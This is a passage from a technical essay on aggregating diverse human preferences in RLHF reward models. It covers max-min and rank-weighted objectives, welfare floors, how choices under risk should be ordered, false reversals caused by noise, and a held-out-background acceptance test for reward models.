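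Collecting more answers doesn't show which group is worst served, because each group's rewards also include an undetermined constant. Suppose response x gives two groups rewards of 1 and 3, while y gives them 2 and 1.5. The minimum is higher for y, but adding 5 to all of the first group's rewards makes it higher for x. Mukherjee and colleagues also prove that, in their framework, the lowest-reward group is the one whose reward spreads probability most evenly over responses. That group may care least about which response is chosen, and it need not be the worst served.

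*RLHF* (2025), a survey, describes Group-Robust DPO, which compares training losses instead. It trains the language model directly on comparisons and gives more weight to groups whose choices the model predicts badly. The survey reports that this method narrowed the gap in loss between the best and worst groups by 34 per cent without lowering the average win rate. But a group's loss can also be high because its members disagree with each other. If they split evenly on every comparison, the group's loss can't fall below 0.69, whereas a group that agrees 90 per cent of the time can reach 0.33. Training may therefore concentrate on a group whose choices no model could predict any better.

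Some objectives that favour the worse off are still sums over users. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, combine users' rewards as

(1/α) × ln[(exp(αr₁) + … + exp(αr_N)) / N].

The result is the average at α = 0 and approaches the minimum as α becomes very negative. One of the formula's axioms, "independence of unconcerned agents", is complete separability across users, so adjusting α can't produce reversals. With α = −1, for example, the formula ranks (8, 8) above (4, 15) whatever the third user gets.

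The limiting case also gives users a reason to exaggerate. Park and colleagues imagine users who report their preferences between two answers as probabilities. One user reports (0.6, 0.4) and everyone else reports (0.2, 0.8). Taking the lowest figure for each answer and rescaling gives (0.33, 0.67). If the lone user instead reports roughly (0.87, 0.13), the result is (0.6, 0.4), which is what that user wanted.

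Wojtowicz and colleagues maximise a weighted total of users' welfare, subject to a floor for each user. This amounts to giving extra weight to the users whom the floors protect. They tested the method on the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot responses. Without floors, maximising the weighted total left some people worse off than choosing responses at random would have. The floors prevented this, but average welfare fell further as the floors rose, mainly because protecting a few people greatly reduced the welfare of others. If the floors are fixed in advance, the method still ranks the outcomes that meet them all by a sum, so an unaffected user can't reverse the choice. Raising every floor to the highest level that all users could reach together turns the method into a max-min rule.

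If users can receive different responses, they don't have to share one compromise. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) uses one comparison per user to learn a policy that depends on which groups a user belongs to. Each group's result is measured by the average utility the group would get from its best single mix of responses, divided by the average utility it actually gets. On human ratings of four coffees, the worst group's ratio averaged 1.08, against 1.28 for a method that gives everyone the same mix. The guarantee also covers overlapping groups, but reaching the same precision for a group one tenth as common takes about ten times as many comparisons in total.

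This aim differs from equality between groups. One group might get 0.83 out of a possible 0.90 and another 0.28 out of a possible 0.30, and the ratio of possible to actual would be below 1.09 for both. Personalised responses also cannot help when the question is who gets a single kidney.

### Deciding who counts

Leaving an unaffected person off the list can change the decision under a wider model, though not under a sum. Suppose the pair share a ward with a patient at 0, while a patient on the next ward is at 20. If only the ward counts, the rank-weighted sum favours (8, 8) by 24 to 23. If both wards count, with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, it favours (4, 15) by 62 to 60.

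The choice comparisons can't determine the right list unless judges have seen cases that differ in who belongs to the group. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that settings such as weights and floors concentrate power in whoever chooses them, and they leave it to governance to decide who that should be. Whoever draws up the list of people has the same kind of power, so the hospital should decide openly who is on it and record the reason.

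### Overruling everyone under risk

Maximising the expected value of a score with background reversals can mean choosing a prospect that everyone affected considers worse. An example is the earlier coin flip with a small bonus of 0.1 added for each person under prospect B.

| | Heads | Tails | Expected rank-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect A | (8, 8, 0) scores 24 | (4, 15, 20) scores 62 | 43 |
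| Prospect B | (4.1, 15.1, 0.1) scores 23.6 | (8.1, 8.1, 20.1) scores 60.6 | 42.1 |

Each person faces the same gamble under prospects A and B, except that B adds 0.1 to both results. If all three care only about their own welfare, they all prefer B whatever their attitude to risk, but A has the higher expected score.

The developer could calculate each person's expected welfare first and then score the results. A would score 49.5 and B 50.1, which matches everyone's preference. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends this order for rank-weighted scores, arguing that maximising expected welfare scores can't guarantee fair treatment. But choosing B means accepting an outcome with a lower score whichever way the coin lands. The recommended objective also can't be split into the per-step rewards that standard reinforcement learning relies on. The hospital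 has to choose between respecting everyone's preferences about their own prospects and maximising the score of the final result.

### Mistaking noise for a value

Suppose judges choose one of two options 55 per cent of the time whatever the background, and a developer collects 40 answers at each of ten backgrounds. A model fitted separately to each background will favour the less popular option at about two of them. The chance of at least one such false reversal is about 90 per cent.

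A model with a single weight on a group feature estimates that weight from all 400 answers, so it can't fit a separate reversal for each background, though it may still use the wrong feature. A developer should therefore prefer this simpler model unless the flexible one predicts choices better at backgrounds left out of both models' training data.

### Matching judgements to models

For each kind of judgement described earlier, this table gives the simplest model that can represent it and what the comparisons must include.

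| Judgement | Simplest adequate model | What the data must include |
|---|---|---|
| Priority for the worse off, without reversals | A sum with a curved term for each person | Affected people at many levels |
| The background changes probabilities but never the favoured option | An increasing function of one sum | Several backgrounds for each pair of options |
| Concern with inequality that causes reversals | A sum minus a gap term, or a rank-weighted sum | Unaffected people below, between and above the affected pair |
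| Concern only for the worst off | The minimum | Cases in which an unaffected person is worst off |
| Concern with average welfare | Total welfare divided by the number of people | Existing populations that vary in size and welfare |
| Balance between groups | A non-linear function of the number in each group | Different existing members |
| Inequality between people with a relationship | A sum minus the gaps between related people | The same welfare levels with different relationships |
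| Preference for a fair draw | A score for each person's chances, or a reward for the whole response | Responses with and without a draw |
| Protection for the worst-served users | A max-min objective, or floors if a minimum standard is enough | Enough answers from each group, and a common scale for their rewards |
| A considered reversal with no known formula | A whole-outcome reward with the background in the prompt | Every fact that judges give as a reason |

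### An acceptance test on held-out backgrounds

Splitting the answers at random makes the test too easy, because the same backgrounds appear in training and testing. The developer should instead keep entire background levels out of training. In this example, three models train with the third person at 0 or 20, in equal proportions, and the test adds 8 and 14. The figures are percentages choosing (8, 8) over (4, 15).

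| | 0 (training) | 8 (held out) | 14 (held out) | 20 (training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 73 | 99 | 27 | 12 |
| Sum over people | 43 | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| Reward difference changes in a straight line with the third person's level | 73 | 45 | 25 | 12 |
| Rank-weighted sum, also trained on other pairs | 73 | 99 | 27 | 12 |

The straight-line model fits both training levels perfectly and does well at 14, but it scores the wrong option higher at 8, an error that testing only at 14 would have missed. At that level, the third person is better off than the worse-off member of the unequal pair, and the judge's preference for (8, 8) is strongest.

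A full test could run as follows.

1. Choose the held-out levels before training. Include one between the affected people, one outside the training range and some pairs of options that the model hasn't seen.
2. Collect new answers at those levels from the judges whose views the reward should capture. About 35 answers are enough to show that a true rate of 27 per cent is below one half, but checking a predicted rate to within 5 points can take about 385.
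3. Compare the favoured option at each level. Fail the model if it favours the wrong one wherever the judges' preference is clear.
4. Compare log loss at the held-out levels with that of the best sum over people. If the wider model isn't clearly better, the reversal may be noise or the formula may be wrong.
5. Add a background that the judges consider irrelevant, such as an ancient Egyptian's welfare. The model should not reverse there.
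6. Raise one person's welfare and lower nobody's, in groups of several sizes. The reward should rise each time, unless the judges have knowingly accepted levelling down.

The developer should report results for each background separately, because an average depends on how common each background is in the test. If the model fails at a held-out level, the developer can train it on the answers from that level, but will then need new levels for the next test.
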